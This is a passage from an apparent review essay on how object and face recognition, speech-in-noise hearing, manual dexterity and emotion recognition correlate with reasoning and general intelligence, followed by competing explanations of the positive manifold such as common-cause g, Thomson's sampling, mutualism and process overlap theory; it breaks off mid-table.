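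However, the figure of 0.01 rested on three studies and has not held up. Walker and colleagues cite a much larger body of evidence, with an average correlation of 0.26 between intelligence and face memory across 23 samples. For face perception, the ability to compare faces that remain in view, the average correlation was 0.42 across 11 studies. They attribute some of the earlier low results to samples of university students and to poor intelligence tests, which took less than ten minutes or covered only one kind of ability.

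Student samples are a problem because a restricted range of participants lowers a correlation, just as unreliable tests do. Suppose that face memory and IQ correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, where IQ has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. Among students with a standard deviation of 9 points, the spread is only 0.6 times as large. Writing r for the correlation in the population and u for this ratio, the expected correlation among the students is

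u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²) = 0.3 ÷ √0.84 ≈ 0.33.

The students differ less in IQ than people in general, so IQ explains less of how they differ in remembering faces. This narrower range can't account for the average correlation of 0.01, because Yovel and colleagues had already corrected for it, and the correction barely changes a correlation near zero. The small number of studies and the choice of intelligence tests are more likely explanations.

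An unusually wide range of participants can instead raise a correlation. *Face perception across the adult lifespan* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.42 between recognising faces and general intelligence among people aged 18 to 88. Older people did worse on both, with correlations of −0.46 between age and face recognition and −0.66 between age and intelligence. Controlling for age reduces the 0.42 to about 0.17, so much of the original correlation reflects the decline of both abilities in old age. Both figures are correct, but 0.42 applies to adults of all ages and 0.17 to people of the same age.

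Walker and colleagues gave 253 adults aged 18 to 49 four cognitive tests and four face tests, one of which involved naming facial expressions. The face tests yielded a general face factor, which correlated with g at 0.48. This is a latent correlation, meaning that it relates the factors behind the tests rather than the test scores themselves. The two factors share 23 per cent of their variance, so most of the variation in face ability is unrelated to g. The researchers suggest that face processing may deserve a place in the CHC model. A positive association with g is one of six requirements for including an ability in that model.

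Face recognition is also partly separate from the recognition of other objects. *Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia* (2020) tested 30 people with lifelong face blindness. Of these, 22 had severely impaired face recognition but a normal ability to recognise novel objects. The separation is less sharp in ordinary people. *Exploring pattern recognition* (Maratos, Chu and colleagues, 2022) tested how well 74 people recognised words, faces, cars and body parts. Scores correlated across these categories, but the researchers needed two components to describe the results.

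The result also depends on which face task a researcher chooses. In *Individual differences in face identity processing* (2018), scores on the Cambridge test correlated between −0.10 and 0.14 with five tests of perceiving letters and positions. A test of judging whether two photographs show the same person correlated at 0.37 with a test of matching familiar figures. Comparing faces side by side seems to draw on a general skill at careful comparison, while remembering a face depends more on something specific to faces.

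### Hearing speech and understanding it

When someone asks for a cup, the listener's ears have to pick up the sound, the brain has to separate the voice from other noises, and the listener has to know what the words mean. Each of these stages can fail for different reasons. CHC theory likewise splits speech comprehension between two broad abilities.

Intelligence tests partly measure how well people understand spoken language. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the best known, includes a group of verbal comprehension tests, and the examiner gives instructions aloud. Vocabulary tests also contribute to most estimates of g. This is partly why people who understand difficult sentences well tend to get high scores.

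Researchers usually study how well people recognize spoken words by playing speech against background noise or other voices and asking listeners to report what they heard. A listener can repeat a test sentence such as "It is a band of steel three inches wide" without drawing any conclusion from it, so these tests measure how well people recognize words and only partly how well they comprehend them.

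*The Association Between Cognitive Performance and Speech-in-Noise Perception for Adult Listeners* (Dryden, Allen and colleagues, 2017) combined 25 studies of 1,026 listeners in total. Their hearing ranged from normal to moderately impaired, and none used hearing aids. Every study included at least one test of speech in noise and one cognitive test. The pooled correlation was 0.31, so cognitive performance accounted for about 10 per cent of the differences in how well listeners heard speech in noise.

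The pooled correlation varied with the kind of cognitive test: 0.39 for processing speed, 0.34 for inhibitory control (ignoring distractions), 0.28 for working memory and 0.26 for remembering events or lists. For acquired knowledge it was 0.18 and not statistically significant. If understanding meaning linked the speech tests to intelligence, knowledge of words should have mattered more. Results were similar whether people listened for speech sounds, words or sentences, although few studies used sounds or words.

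We can learn very little about reasoning from these figures, because only two of the 59 cognitive measures in the 25 studies tested fluid reasoning, too few for a pooled estimate. The 0.31 mostly means that people with good memory and attention are somewhat better at hearing speech in noise.

The correlation may also be lower among people with normal hearing. Dryden and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of adults with normal hearing that found an average correlation of only 0.12 between hearing sentences in noise and one test of working memory. Younger people with healthy ears vary less in both abilities, which could explain part of the difference. But the earlier meta-analysis also relied on a single memory test, and in Dryden and colleagues' own data the correlation was the same with and without listeners who had moderate hearing loss.

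The study with the most thorough intelligence testing found an even weaker link. In *Factors Underlying Individual Differences in Speech-Recognition Threshold (SRT) in Noise*, Humes (2021) gave 137 adults aged 47 to 94 all 13 parts of the Wechsler scale. Humes also played them loud speech against a babble of voices and measured each person's threshold, which is how much louder than the babble the speech had to be for them to get half the words right. People who needed extra volume to follow the intelligence test wore an amplifier so that poor hearing wouldn't lower their scores.

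For the sentence test, the predictors together explained about 60 per cent of the differences in people's scores. Hearing loss accounted for 46 percentage points, and a measure of how much of the speech was audible accounted for another 10. Age added nearly 2 points and verbal comprehension 1.3. Processing speed and perceptual organisation, which includes pattern puzzles, did not add significantly.

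The method may understate the importance of intelligence. Hearing and many mental abilities both decline with age, and entering hearing loss into the calculation first attributes any overlap between them to hearing loss. Humes also split the cognitive scores into four uncorrelated components, so the analysis contains no single measure of g. Even so, the correlation between verbal comprehension and the speech threshold, before adjusting for other variables, was only 0.16 in the expected direction, and a close relationship would very likely have produced a larger one.

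Whether cognitive ability affects how well people follow speech seems to depend on their hearing. Humes describes a study in which 41 older adults listened to speech in five conditions. Among those with normal hearing, a cognitive ability was the only significant predictor of performance in two conditions. Among those with impaired hearing, hearing loss was the only significant predictor in all five, even though they wore hearing aids. A good memory is little help to listeners who can't pick up the sounds, but people with normal hearing may fail to follow speech because they lose track of the sentence.

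*Relationships Between Auditory Processing and Cognitive Abilities in Adults* (Davidson and Souza, 2023), a more recent review of 126 articles, describes the findings as mixed. How well people understood distorted or noisy speech was fairly consistently related to their working memory or processing speed. How well they judged the order of sounds was related to working memory, fluid reasoning or broader cognitive scores. But many studies found no significant relationship, and Davidson and Souza conclude that the results do not establish a direct link.

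A modest correlation would produce mixed results in small studies. The 25 studies in the 2017 meta-analysis averaged 41 listeners each. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of that size has only about an even chance of reaching statistical significance. Davidson and Souza counted how many relationships were significant but did not estimate their average size, so their review gives no reason to abandon the earlier estimate of about 0.3.

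### Sensory discrimination and g

Spearman thought the general ability to tell sensations apart was almost the same as general intelligence. Modern studies of single tasks find much weaker relationships. According to *Visual orientation discrimination skills are tightly linked* (2023), perceptual tasks typically correlate with IQ at 0.2 to 0.4.

Spearman could still be right despite these low figures, because a latent correlation can be much higher than the correlation between any two tests. Correcting for unreliability removes only random error, while a latent estimate also removes whatever is specific to each test, such as the effect of musical experience on a test of pitch.

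An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that tests of pitch, colour, weight and length each load 0.5 on a general discrimination factor, that this factor correlates at 0.8 with g, and that a reasoning test loads 0.8 on g. The expected correlation between the pitch test and the reasoning test is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two researchers studying the same people could therefore correctly report different correlations, 0.8 between the discrimination factor and g, and 0.32 between the two tests.

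In this example, the discrimination factor explains only a quarter of the differences in telling pitches apart, and g explains 16 per cent of them (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and 0.4² = 0.16). The higher figure shows that the small part the sensory tests have in common is closely related to intelligence, but most of what makes someone good at hearing pitch is not. A strong latent correlation therefore suggests some common influence, but it is poor evidence that a reasoning test could replace a sensory test.

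*Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (2022) reports that in early studies of very simple mental tasks, a single task typically shared about 10 per cent of its variance with an intelligence test. Later studies using batteries of tasks and latent methods found closer relationships. In the study by Gronau and colleagues, the total score on four tests of judging line length, angles, circle size and dot spacing correlated with g at 0.50, or about 0.57 after correction for unreliability. However, all four tests asked people to find the odd one out, so some of the correlation may come from being good at that kind of test.

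Attention may explain much of the connection. In *Factors affecting pitch discrimination performance* (2017), a study of healthy volunteers, all eleven cognitive measures were related to telling pitches apart, most strongly those for attention and executive control. After the researchers accounted for overall cognitive performance, only the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the word itself, was still clearly related to pitch discrimination. The ability to tell apart sounds of different durations also explained about 16 per cent of the differences in pitch discrimination, and general intelligence could not fully account for that link. Hearing abilities therefore have something in common besides their connection with g.

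Some single perceptual tasks have produced far higher correlations. *Visual orientation discrimination skills are tightly linked* describes work by Melnick and colleagues, who found correlations of 0.64 and 0.71 between IQ and how strongly the visual system suppresses large, background-like movement. Judging by the significance levels, the first figure came from only about a dozen participants and the second from around fifty. Strong suppression makes large moving patterns harder to see, so the people with high IQs were not simply better at seeing. They may have been better at filtering out irrelevant information, which also helps with reasoning.

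### What the correlations mean for individuals

A correlation is easier to judge as a prediction about one person. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for reasoning has a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of also being in the top half for another ability, where r is the correlation between the two. With no correlation, the probability is 50 per cent. It rises to about 58 per cent for face memory (r = 0.26) and 72 per cent for *o* (uncorrected r = 0.63). For hearing speech in noise, it is about 60 per cent if the correlation of 0.31 with cognitive tests in general also holds for reasoning.

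Visual abilities are too loosely related to be treated as a single ability within intelligence. Object recognition is general enough to count as one broad ability and is substantially related to reasoning, but face memory is much more independent, and many basic visual skills hardly correlate with each other. Among speech tests, only those that measure understanding what was said, rather than just catching the words, are clearly close to what intelligence tests measure.

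Vision and speech can also both correlate with reasoning and still correlate only weakly with each other. If general cognitive ability were all they had in common, the correlation between recognising objects and hearing speech in noise would be the product of their correlations with that ability, 0.63 × 0.31, or about 0.2. That is similar to the correlation between one visual search task and another.

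## Do skilled hands and a good eye for emotion go with reasoning ability?

How closely visual and speech abilities correlate with reasoning depends on the task researchers choose. The same is true of manual skill, which psychologists usually study as part of psychomotor ability. Psychomotor tests require both perception and movement, whereas most cognitive tests require little more movement than marking an answer.

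### What tests of the hands ask people to do

The simplest tests of hand skill use pegs. In *Aging affects motor planning for grasping everyday objects*, Galliou, Toussaint and Rulleau (2026) gave adults 30 seconds to put small pegs into the holes of a board, one at a time, with the right hand. People aged 18 to 30 placed about 15 pegs on average, and people aged 65 or over placed between 8 and 9. The similar Nine-Hole Peg Test measures how many seconds a person takes to finish.

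Other tests require several limbs to work together. Pavlinac Dodig, Qazzafi and colleagues (2023), in *The Associations between Results in Different Domains of Cognitive and Psychomotor Abilities*, used a panel on which up to three lights come on at once. The person presses a button with the left or right hand for a light in the top row, and a pedal with the left or right foot for one in the bottom row. The next lights appear only after they press the correct combination.

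*High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment* (Draheim, Sibley and colleagues, 2025) describes the US Navy's tests for would-be pilots. Candidates track aircraft on a screen, using a throttle in the left hand for one task and a joystick in the right hand for another. They do the two tasks separately, then together, and finally together while dealing with simulated emergencies.

These tests probably measure several abilities. The psychologist Edwin Fleishman distinguished finger dexterity, arm-hand steadiness and the coordination of several limbs, among others. Strength is also a separate ability. In *Quantifying dexterity and grip strength associations between age, cognitive function (MoCA)*, Kannan, Pallapothu and colleagues (2026) tested 304 healthy adults aged 20 to 79 and found that those with a stronger grip were only slightly faster on the peg test. After adjustment for age, sex and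 race, the correlations between grip strength and speed ranged from 0.15 to 0.24, depending on the hands compared.

Planning a grasp may also be separate from carrying it out. People often twist their hand awkwardly to pick up an overturned glass so that the hand is comfortable once the glass is upright. Galliou and colleagues tested this kind of planning with sentences such as "take the pencil to write on a sheet", each followed by a picture of the object pointing left or right. Participants pressed a key to show whether they would grasp the object from above or below.

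Among the 39 older adults, those who took longer to choose a grip also tended to place fewer pegs (r = −0.33), but the two were unrelated among the 30 younger adults (r = 0.03). With so few people, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

### Manual skill and reasoning

Kannan and colleagues also gave their participants the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point screening test for mild cognitive impairment. People who were slower with the pegs tended to score lower (r = −0.24 in 298 people, after the same adjustments), so the two measures shared about 6 per cent of their variance. Grip strength was unrelated to the cognitive scores, which makes it less likely that the correlation only reflects good physical health. The unadjusted correlation, calculated from the study's other figures, is roughly −0.36, but age inflates it, as it does with face recognition.

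Neither figure is good evidence about reasoning. About a fifth of the participants got full marks on the screening test, so it couldn't separate good reasoners from excellent ones, which probably lowered the correlation. Much of the test also measures other things, such as memory and language. Memory was the only part that clearly correlated with peg times (−0.22). The part on executive function, which is arguably closer to reasoning, correlated at −0.11, which was not statistically significant. There was also no significant correlation for the non-dominant hand, although one would expect general dexterity to show up in both hands.

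Pavlinac Dodig and colleagues used a much better measure of reasoning, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Among 224 medical students, those with higher scores tended to be faster on the hand-and-foot task (r = −0.40), on a simpler task of pressing the button below whichever of nine lights came on (−0.30), and on easy sums (−0.48). Medical students are a selected group, so the correlations may be stronger in the general population.

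However, these students had only 45 minutes for 36 puzzles, so quick thinking probably helped them on both the puzzles and the timed tasks. The movements in the hand-and-foot task are also easy, and the hard part is working out which limbs to use. Since sums correlated with reasoning at least as strongly as either movement task, the results may reflect speed of thought more than skilled movement.

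### Is psychomotor ability cognitive?

Psychologists disagree about whether psychomotor ability is a cognitive ability. Draheim and colleagues write that Carroll left it out of his model of intelligence and that many lines of research suggest motor skills are largely independent of cognitive ones. Later versions of the CHC model added psychomotor speed (how fast the fingers and limbs move) and then a broader psychomotor ability that includes dexterity and coordination. Supporters of the change argued that psychomotor ability correlates with general intelligence, influences scores on modern intelligence tests and matters in neurological examinations.

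The psychologist Paul Fitts had a more basic reason for counting motor skill as cognitive. He argued that nobody can study human movement apart from the senses that guide it, so every motor skill is partly perceptual. This supports the claim that seeing and grasping share mechanisms, but abilities that share mechanisms need not correlate. Correlations with g aren't enough to settle whether motor skill is cognitive. If psychologists counted an ability as cognitive only when it correlated with g, the positive manifold, the finding that cognitive abilities correlate positively with one another, would be true by definition.

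Draheim and colleagues also describe placing each psychomotor task on two scales, one for how much perception and thought it requires and one for how complex the movement is. The peg test requires little thought but fairly precise movement, while the hand-and-foot task requires more thought and only simple movements. If thought is what links these tasks to reasoning, the hand-and-foot task should have the higher correlation, and it does. But the two studies used different cognitive tests and tested different kinds of people, so this is only weak evidence.

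Draheim and colleagues had 146 flight students and 119 enlisted sailors take the Navy's psychomotor tests six times over two days. Scores rose a great deal with practice, people's rankings changed, and performance still hadn't levelled off by the sixth attempt. So a correlation between reasoning and first-attempt scores may not hold for later attempts.

Draheim and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist Phillip Ackerman, who observed that practice on tests of fluid reasoning usually makes people's scores more alike and lowers their correlations with general intelligence. The same could happen with psychomotor tests. Suppose that real differences between people initially account for 8 units of variance and random error for 2, which gives a reliability of 0.8. If practice reduces the real differences to 2 units and leaves the error unchanged, the reliability falls to 0.5. A correlation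 of 0.40 with reasoning would then fall to

0.40 × √(0.5 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.32.

The correlation could fall further if people reason their way through a new task at first and later do it automatically. But practice doesn't always weaken correlations. The Navy's psychomotor tests predicted later flight training scores about equally well at all six attempts.

First attempts at a panel of lights and pedals are better evidence about learning an unfamiliar skill than about everyday grasping. The tests also leave out much of what makes grasping difficult. Pegs are rigid and all the same size, so moving them doesn't require judging weight or how hard to squeeze, as picking up a full paper cup does. Pressing buttons involves no grasping. The planning task requires choosing a grip, and Galliou and colleagues cite evidence that answers on such tasks correlate strongly with how people actually grasp, but they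 didn't compare the task with a test of reasoning.

### How well people read emotions

In the short form of the Geneva Emotion Recognition Test, participants watch 42 clips, each under four seconds long, of actors expressing emotions. The actors speak in an invented language, so participants have to rely on face, posture and tone of voice. After each clip, they choose one of 14 emotions, which include similar pairs such as fear and anxiety. The correct answer is the emotion the actor meant to express.

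In *Intelligence and Sensory Sensitivity as Predictors of Emotion Recognition Ability*, Schlegel, Witmer and Rammsayer (2017) gave this test and a set of nonverbal reasoning puzzles to 214 adults aged 18 to 30. Participants recognised 71 per cent of the emotions on average, compared with about 7 per cent expected from guessing. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.21.

Women did better on the emotion test and men did slightly better on the puzzles, so combining the two groups hid part of the relationship. Being male correlated at −0.30 with emotion recognition and at 0.14 with reasoning. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third variable gives

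(0.21 − (−0.30 × 0.14)) ÷ √((1 − 0.30²) × (1 − 0.14²)) ≈ 0.27,

which agrees, apart from rounding, with the published figure of 0.26. Both tests are fairly reliable (about 0.80 and 0.92), so correcting for measurement error raises 0.26 only to about 0.30.

*A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2020) found a similar result using much more evidence. It combined 471 results from 133 samples and found an average correlation of 0.19. The correlation was similar for fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, spatial ability, memory and processing speed. Measures of academic achievement, such as college entrance scores, were unrelated to emotion recognition, even though exam results usually correlate well with intelligence.

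The average probably understates the relationship for good tests, because correlations were higher when the emotion test was more reliable, covered more emotions, or combined face, voice and body instead of showing still pictures. *New Tests to Measure Individual Differences in Matching and Labelling Facial Expressions* cites a correlation of 0.18 between IQ and recognizing emotion from voices alone among 1,311 people. *Age, gender, and puberty influence the development of facial emotion recognition* reports 0.31 for faces among 474 children and adolescents.

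The relationship seems to extend to people with very high IQs. Egeland (2019), in *Emotion Perception in Members of Norwegian Mensa*, found that 63 members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, recognised emotions better than 101 other adults did. But people choose whether to join Mensa, so its members may not be typical of people with very high IQs.

Reading emotions seems to be a fairly general ability in itself. *The structure of multi-modal emotion recognition ability* found a single factor spanning faces, bodies and voices in 284 people. Someone good at noticing sadness in a face is therefore likely to be better than average at hearing it in a voice.

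### Abilities concerned with people and with things

Some psychologists suspect that understanding people draws on different abilities from understanding numbers or shapes. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, tested this with 2,322 correlations from 87 studies. After correcting for unreliability, they found average correlations of 0.74 among abilities concerned with things, 0.43 among abilities concerned with people, and 0.29 between the two kinds.

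The abilities concerned with people don't form a tight group, though. Social intelligence, which includes judging how to act in social situations, correlated with emotional intelligence at 0.23, less than the average correlation between abilities concerned with people and abilities concerned with things. Emotion recognition tests correlated with each other at 0.57 but with more general tests of emotional intelligence at 0.33.

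Some of these figures also depend on large corrections for unreliability. The least reliable social intelligence test had a reliability of 0.10, and dividing by the square root of 0.10 more than triples a correlation.

Bryan and Mayer's corrected correlations between emotional intelligence and abilities concerned with things range from 0.17 to 0.29. The average of 0.19 in the 2020 meta-analysis was uncorrected. Correcting it gives about 0.24, assuming a reliability of 0.74 for the emotion tests, which is Bryan and Mayer's average for emotional intelligence tests, and 0.85 for the intelligence tests. The relationship is therefore real but weak in both meta-analyses.

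### Emotional intelligence as a broad ability

MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, proposed adding emotional intelligence to the CHC model as a broad ability, alongside fluid reasoning and visual processing. To test this, they compared models with a single factor, several correlated factors, and both g and narrower factors. Hendel and Brysbaert (2026), in *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, report that emotional intelligence loaded on g almost as strongly as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge.

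Emotional intelligence as a whole can load strongly on g even if reading emotional cues loads weakly. Emotional intelligence also includes understanding what causes emotions and knowing how to manage them, and tests of these skills often involve reasoning about written stories. Schlegel and colleagues' 2017 paper cites an earlier meta-analysis in which emotion perception correlated with cognitive ability at only 0.10, the lowest correlation among the four parts of emotional intelligence. The evidence for placing emotional intelligence under g is therefore stronger than the evidence for placing the reading of emotional cues there.

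MacCann and colleagues relied on a single test, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test. According to the manuscript *Emotional Intelligence as a Second Stratum Factor*, this makes it hard to tell the peculiarities of the test from the nature of the ability. The published version of that manuscript, *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019), used different tests with 830 people and again found that emotional intelligence was best described as a hierarchy of more specific abilities, including emotion perception.

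Another objection concerns how testers decide which answers are correct. The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test uses consensus scoring, in which the score for an answer is the share of a reference group that chose it. If 80 per cent of the group thought a face showed no anger, anyone who agrees gets 0.80. But if the person was hiding their anger and only the most perceptive 20 per cent noticed, those perceptive people would get 0.20 for being right. Such scoring can identify people who are worse than most at reading emotions, but not those who are better.

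The Geneva test avoids this by treating the emotion the actor intended as the correct answer, although an actor may express an emotion badly, and real emotions may look different from acted ones. Other tests describe a situation in words. In one item, an irritating neighbour moves away, and test-takers say how Eve is most likely to feel. The correct answer is presumably relief. Geiger, Olderbak and Wilhelm (2024), in *Show Me What You Got*, doubt that the answers scored as correct on such tests always are, and note that the tests depend heavily on reading.

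In three studies with 237, 141 and 123 participants, Geiger and colleagues asked people to pose emotional expressions and used software to score how well they did. Skill at posing was moderately to strongly related to skill at reading emotions and other social cues, but only weakly related to general cognitive ability. The software scores every face the same way, but someone still has to define what a sad face looks like. Posing is also only a small part of responding well to a distressed friend.

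Hendel and Brysbaert raise a more serious doubt about whether emotion tests measure emotional skill at all. They gave 227 adults aged 30 to 60 four such tests, two tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, and questionnaires about empathy and social life. Scores on the emotion tests clustered with scores on the knowledge tests and were unrelated to how empathetic or socially successful people said they were. People who did well on the Geneva test even tended to report less social confidence (r = −0.30).

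Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four tests used only six common emotion words and still belonged to the cluster. In the 2020 meta-analysis, emotion recognition was no more closely related to acquired knowledge than to fluid reasoning. People may also be poor judges of their own social skills.

Hendel and Brysbaert describe a study with a more objective outcome, police officers' use of force. Officers who were better at reading emotions in body-camera videos used force less often. The correlation was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for shift and precinct, so it may have reflected when and where the officers worked.

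### Testing Gardner's intelligences together

According to Gardner's theory, tests of linguistic, spatial, bodily and interpersonal ability should be largely independent. Visser tested this in her thesis, *Beyond g*, which has the same title as her 2006 article with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon. She gave 200 people two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences and a separate test of general cognitive ability.

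The tests generally correlated positively with one another, and there was a large general factor. A mathematical reasoning test and a test of classifying things from the natural world had the highest loadings on it. The linguistic, spatial and interpersonal tests also correlated significantly with general cognitive ability, but the musical tests, the bodily-kinaesthetic tests and one of the two tests of intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself) did not.

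Gardner therefore seems to be wrong about most of his intelligences but may be right about skilled movement. With 200 people, a correlation must reach about 0.14 to be significant, so the observed correlations for the bodily tests must have been lower. The true values could still be as high as about 0.27, which is consistent with a weak relationship like the one Kannan and colleagues found with pegs, but not with one as strong as the 0.40 for the hand-and-foot task.

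The table below gives the best available estimate of the correlation between each of the four capacities and reasoning. A positive figure means that better performance goes with better reasoning, even where the original score was a time.

| Capacity | Correlation with reasoning | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | About 0.6 for recognising objects; 0.2 to 0.4 for single perceptual tasks | Fair. The higher figure comes from 154 adults who took varied tests, but visual skills differ too much for one figure to cover them all. |
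| Grasping | Perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 | Poor. Kannan and colleagues used pegs and a screening test, and Pavlinac Dodig and colleagues used buttons and pedals. Neither tested everyday grasping. |
| Speech comprehension | About 0.3 for hearing speech in noise; probably higher for understanding difficult language | Poor for reasoning. The 0.3 comes from 25 studies, mostly of memory, attention and speed, and intelligence tests themselves include language. |
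| Reading emotional cues | About 0.2, or nearer 0.3 with good tests | Good. Schlegel and colleagues combined 133 samples, though doubts remain about what the tests measure. |

These figures come from different groups of people and leave open how the capacities correlate with one another. If two abilities correlate with reasoning at a and b, their correlation with each other can be anything within

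a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²)).

Scores on the peg test correlate 0.24 with reasoning, and scores on emotion recognition correlate 0.19 with it. Given only those two figures, the correlation between the peg test and emotion recognition could be anywhere from −0.91 to almost 1. If reasoning were all the two had in common, it would be 0.24 × 0.19, or about 0.05.

Very few studies have measured even three of the capacities in the same people. Schlegel and colleagues' 2017 study included two simple sensory tests. After adjustment for gender, people who were better at judging the length of light flashes were slightly better at recognising emotions (r = 0.23), but the correlation between telling tones apart and recognising emotions was not significant (r = 0.11).

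In *Recognizing and Looking at Masked Emotional Faces in Alexithymia*, more accurate recognition of emotions was associated with intelligence but not with psychomotor functioning. The psychomotor test involved joining numbers and letters with a pencil, which requires very little dexterity. Visser's thesis comes closest to covering all four capacities, but it covers spatial and linguistic ability, which are not the same as seeing well and understanding speech.

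## If abilities go together, must one thing be causing it?

People who reason well tend to be somewhat better than average at recognising objects, using their hands, hearing speech in noise and reading emotions. One underlying ability could produce this pattern, but so could separate abilities that share some parts or help one another develop. The four capacities would express a single thing only if one ability lay behind them all, and we can't tell from correlations alone whether one does.

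### Causes and indexes

A reflective construct causes the scores that measure it. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the example of mediocre thermometers. Their readings rise and fall together because temperature affects them all, and a factor analysis would recover the temperature. A formative construct consists of its components. An economic index, for example, summarises the performance of many companies, but a rise in the index doesn't make any of them prosper.

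In a reflective model,

score on a test = loading × construct + a remainder specific to the test,

while in a formative model,

construct = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The two models differ in what happens when someone removes a component. Discarding one of ten thermometers makes the average reading less precise, but the other nine still measure temperature. Dropping housing from a price index produces a different index, which may fall while the old one rises. A battery of tests can therefore leave out grasping and still measure g if g is reflective, but if g is formative, leaving it out changes what the total means.

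The two models also differ over what a gain from training means. Even if g causes differences in every score, practice on one test could raise that score alone without changing g. A treatment that improved g itself would raise all the scores in proportion to their loadings, so a test with a loading of 0.8 would gain twice as much as a test with a loading of 0.4. In a formative model, the construct is only the weighted total of its components, so a gain of 10 points on a component with a weight of a quarter raises the construct itself by 2.5 points.

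The students who learned to recite dozens of digits therefore don't settle whether abilities go together because of a single cause. A defender of reflective g can say that practice raised their scores on that test without raising g, and a critic can say that it improved one component of an index.

### A common cause, or many small ones

Spearman and Jensen explained the positive manifold by a common cause, g, which differs between people and affects their performance on every mental test. This explanation is simple and accounts well for the correlations. Its main weakness is that researchers have not agreed on what g is after more than a century of work. Van der Maas and colleagues mention brain size, working memory and processing speed as candidates, and report that no such hypothesis has been accepted.

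The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative in 1916. In his sampling theory, the mind has many small processes, each test draws on some of them, and two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones.

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose there are only six processes, that people's levels of them are unrelated, and that all six vary equally. A person's score on each test is the sum of four of them:

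- Puzzles: processes 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Vocabulary: processes 3, 4, 5 and 6.
- Memory: processes 1, 2, 5 and 6.

The correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share, divided by the square root of the product of the number of processes each one uses. Each test uses four processes and each pair of tests shares two, so every correlation is 2 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 0.5. A factor analysis would produce one general factor that fits perfectly, with a loading of about 0.71 on each test, even though no process contributes to all three tests and nobody in the example has a general ability.

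If we add a grasping test that uses process 1 and three processes of its own, it correlates at 0.25 with puzzles and memory and at zero with vocabulary. A modest correlation between manual skill and reasoning could therefore come from a small overlap, such as the need to concentrate during both tests.

Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that some narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should draw on few processes. They also pointed out that repeating digits forwards and backwards sometimes correlate only modestly, although the two tasks overlap. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. They think some sampling is inevitable because nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one thing.

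### Abilities that help one another grow

The third explanation, mutualism, comes from models of ecosystems in which species benefit one another. Similarly, a child with a larger vocabulary can reason about more things, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. Van der Maas and colleagues also list perception and action as abilities that support each other's growth, which is directly relevant to seeing and grasping.

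Their equation for the growth of ability i is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is changing. The growth rate is aᵢ, and Kᵢ is the ceiling the ability would reach without help. The first term makes growth speed up and then level off as the ability approaches its ceiling. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. Each ceiling depends partly on genes and partly on the environment. The model assumes that a person's ceilings for different abilities are unrelated, so it starts with no general ability.

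Setting the rate of change to zero shows where growth ends:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus the help it gets from the others. With ten abilities, equally variable ceilings and a strength of 0.07 for every link, the equations give a correlation of about 0.42 between any two abilities, which is close to the average for real mental tests.

Such weak links would be hard to detect through training. In this example, if one ability's ceiling were raised enough to lift that ability by 10 points, each of the others would eventually rise by only 1.6 points. Practice that raised the ability without raising its ceiling would have no lasting effect. Mutualism is therefore compatible with the finding that training one ability usually does little for others.

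When all the links between abilities are equally strong, mutualism predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single common cause with equal loadings, so no analysis of the test scores could tell the two apart.

Gignac has argued against mutualism that g appears to be stable from the age of three, whereas abilities that strengthen one another should become more closely correlated during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. Evidence from child development could help distinguish the two explanations, since they can predict different patterns in childhood even when they predict the same pattern in adults.

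### Process overlap theory

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised Thomson's idea by specifying which processes tests have in common. In their process overlap theory, the most important are executive processes, which keep attention on the task and suppress distractions. Each test also needs processes specific to its content, such as words or shapes. Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021), in *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, explain that executive processes contribute to a wider range of tests than content-specific ones do, which produces the positive manifold even though no single process contributes to every test.

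Thomson added processes together, so strength in one could make up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway treat the executive processes as a bottleneck. In a simplified example, suppose a person solves a puzzle only if their attention and spatial skill both succeed, with chances of 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of solving it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Perfect spatial skill would raise that chance only to 0.5, but raising attention's chance of success to 0.9 would raise it to 0.81.

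Poor attention limits performance on every test in this way, so test scores should correlate more strongly among low scorers than among high scorers, and researchers have found that they do. The theory also fits the finding that attention explains much of the link between telling pitches apart and general cognitive performance.

The four explanations differ in what they predict if one ability changes permanently.

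| Explanation | If one ability improves | If injury damages one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Others stay the same unless g itself improves | Others stay the same unless the injury affects g |
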